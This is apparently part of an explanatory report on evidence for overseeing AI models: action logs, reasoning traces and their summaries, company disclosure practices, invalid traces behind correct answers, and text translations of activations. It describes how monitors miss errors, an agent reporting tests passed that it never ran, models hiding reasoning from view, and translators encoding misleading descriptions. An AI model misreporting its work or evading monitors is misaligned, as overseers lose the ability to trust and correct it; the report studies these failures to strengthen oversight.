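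Giving users the whole log removes the agent's control over what they see, but few people will read 59 actions to check four claims. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people missed errors even when they could see the full list of steps. Because every participant had that list, the results don't show how much it helped. Testing this would require giving one group only the report and another group the report and the log, with the same planted errors.

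## Summaries of a model's reasoning and text translations of its internal activity

An action log can show that an agent never ran the tests, but not why it reported that they had passed. To find out, a reviewer needs evidence of how the model reached its answer. The model writes a reasoning trace as it computes its answer, and another model often condenses that trace into the reasoning summary the reviewer reads. Meaning can be lost at each step. The table adapts the account in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

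| Link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Computation to trace | The trace omits something that determined the answer, or gives reasons that played no part in it |
| Trace to summary | The summary drops hedges, abandoned attempts and corrections, or makes the reasoning look more coherent than it was |
| Summary to reviewer | The reviewer misreads the summary or can't tell that the argument is wrong |

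A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Fidelity is how closely a rewrite matches the meaning of its source text, so a summary can have perfect fidelity to an unfaithful trace. A behaviour is monitorable for a particular reviewer, whether a person or a model, if that reviewer can detect it from the trace or the answer more often than a simple rule of thumb would.

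### Faithful traces and useful ones

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for a faithful trace. P is the prompt, C is the trace and A is the answer.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads the trace can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the trace.
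- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace fails the second condition if a hint in the prompt changed the answer but is not mentioned in the trace. Jia and colleagues studied graduate-level science questions where adding a hint had changed a model's answer. The hint's influence was acknowledged in 89.4% of traces from one small open model, Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.3% from another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A summariser that works only from the trace cannot restore information missing from it.

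Faithfulness is hard to measure even with full access to a model. One of the team's automatic measures, which records how far a model's answer shifts when the trace is hidden, ranked these two models in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues show that a reviewer can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to look for security flaws in code, then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade its analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It chose the right grade 42% of the time, but grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only four of the 34 incorrect ones.

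In one of these, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory to copy it. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a text. The functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character, so this cannot happen. The jury unanimously accepted the argument anyway. Two people who judged the same material agreed moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better reviewers.

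In their other experiment, some prompts included a statement that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and the reviewer, GPT-5.4, had to identify the cases in which this had swayed the model. It was right in all 22 cases, but this doesn't show that it needed the trace. Every swayed answer was the one attributed to the expert, and the others were all correct, so a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well.

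Li and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list each link the claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, an outsider's conclusion from a closed model's reasoning summary is at best conditional, because the outsider has to assume that the summary matches the trace.

### What the companies disclose

Technical guides from AI companies explain what developers can see of a model's reasoning. They include Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

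| Company and models | Raw trace | Summary | Who writes the summary | Reason for withholding the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current Claude models | Never | On request | A different model | "Preventing misuse" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | No | On request | An unnamed "summarizer" | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request | Not stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | Only in encrypted form | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
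| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes | n/a | n/a | n/a |

OpenAI also withholds the raw text for its newer GPT-6.2 Astra. By default, developers using the latest Claude models see neither the trace nor a summary. Anthropic's main reason is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Developers still pay for every token of the trace, so they can tell roughly how long it was but not what it contained.

Some companies used to show more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 guide *extended thinking* says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries. Box's *xai grok 3 mini beta model card* lists raw reasoning traces as accessible for a Grok model released in April 2025.

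Anthropic does not say what misuse it wants to prevent. One possibility is copying by distillation, which means training another model on the traces. In an earlier guide, DeepSeek offered users access to traces so that they could "view, display, and distill" them. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep its traces from competitors, though it may also have other reasons.

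A model can reason extensively and still return no summary. Google warns that a summary may be empty, for example because the reasoning involved images. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply apparently from company staff confirmed that o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when developers had given it tools. Agents depend on tools, so summaries were most likely to be missing for the work that most needs review.

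### Whether summaries keep what a reviewer needs

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the reasoning but gives no measurements alongside that claim. Its example is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary consists of three divisions and the result, 21, all of which anyone can check. Readers cannot tell from it whether the model first tried another method or doubted its answer, but that hardly matters for this question. If a model is asked for a diagnosis, however, the doctor may most need to see the illness it considered and rejected.

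A separate model that summarises the reasoning may be less likely to defend the answer, since it did not produce it, but it may also fail to follow the argument. In August 2026, the software developer Armin Ronacher could only presume that companies with closed models use "a simple model" to write these summaries. In experiments by Belem and colleagues, small models often raised the certainty of the scientific findings they rewrote, and a summariser might do the same to tentative reasoning. Kim and Lee's trained translator kept a solver's answer but sometimes dropped a step that a reader needed.

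These are only analogies. A direct test would compare summaries with the reasoning traces they were made from. Li and colleagues tested raw traces and left summaries to future work. Outsiders can't see a closed model's traces, so the company would have to run the comparison or give auditors access.

Researchers can still study what summaries lose in general by using models whose traces are public. They could have another model summarise DeepSeek's traces, then randomly assign reviewers to read either the trace or the summary. Both groups would answer the same questions, such as whether a hint influenced the answer, which step was the least certain and whether the argument contains an error. The results would show what a typical summary loses, though not what Anthropic's or Google's summaries lose.

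### Right answers from invalid traces

A perfectly faithful summary can still mislead if the reasoning trace it summarizes is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct answer comes with an invalid argument. They trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. The training traces were all valid, and no training problem needed more than 15 operations. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

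| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no fault visible in the trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last two columns cover only correct answers. On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers had an invalid trace. About half of those invalid traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a checker could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

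Puduppully and colleagues give an example of such a fault. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the model should add the salivary glands to the manatee's other organs. If it adds the number of manatees in the marsh instead, it gets the same total. A summary that describes this step as "added up each manatee's organs" would hide the mistake. One that keeps the wrong step would be more faithful and would at least let a careful reviewer catch it. The mistake matters even though the answer is right, because the same method would fail in any problem where the two numbers differ.

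A trace can also help a model without making sense to a reader. When the researchers scrambled the opening sentences of the training traces, about a fifth of the text, the model learned to write scrambled openings too. None of its traces was valid, but it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems solved 82% of problems within the training range, but a model trained to answer without a trace solved 88%, so this result doesn't show that the unrelated traces helped.

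These models were tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to leading systems. They also didn't test whether the traces were faithful to the models' internal reasoning, and a model may reason well internally but write it down badly. The most relevant result for oversight is that traces that were almost always valid on familiar problems became unreliable on harder ones. A company that tests its summaries only on routine questions could therefore overestimate how far reviewers can trust them.

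### From internal activity to text

Traces may also be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Steps that a model doesn't write down are missing from both its trace and any summary of the trace. The institute also reported that these models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

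One alternative is to translate the computation itself. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read. *Activation Oracles*, a December 2025 project listed in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, trained language models to take their own activations as input in place of words and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Developers can train such a tool on questions with known answers, such as what subject the model was reading about, and then ask it questions they can't already answer.

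Another design doesn't need known answers. One model describes the activations in words, and a second model, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the original numbers. Researchers can score the result like this:

> score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt numbers ÷ error of always guessing the average)

The error is the average squared difference from the original numbers. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average.

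A description can score highly and still omit something important. Suppose 99% of the variation in a model's activations reflects the topic of the conversation and 1% reflects whether the model suspects it is being tested. A description that gives the topic perfectly but leaves out the suspicion scores 0.99, although the suspicion is what a safety reviewer wants to know about. The two models could also develop a code. If the first always writes "ships" when the activations concern chemistry, the second can learn to rebuild the activations perfectly from a description that misleads every human reader.

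Questions with known answers are also a weak test when the text already gives the answer, and this problem affects simpler tools too. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to detect whether a trace contained certain steps, such as identifying a security flaw. The classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but classifiers that read only the words of the trace did about as well. The activations may therefore have provided no information beyond the text. A better test would ask about something the model knows but has not read or written in the conversation.

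Researchers can also alter the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts. Li and colleagues removed the part of the activations that their classifier associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random part. This is some evidence that the model uses what the classifier found, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

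Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. The company runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute likewise thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

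Even an imperfect translation can be useful when it conflicts with the trace, because the conflict gives a reviewer a reason to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the translator may have just recovered the trace's words from the activations, which would not be independent confirmation.
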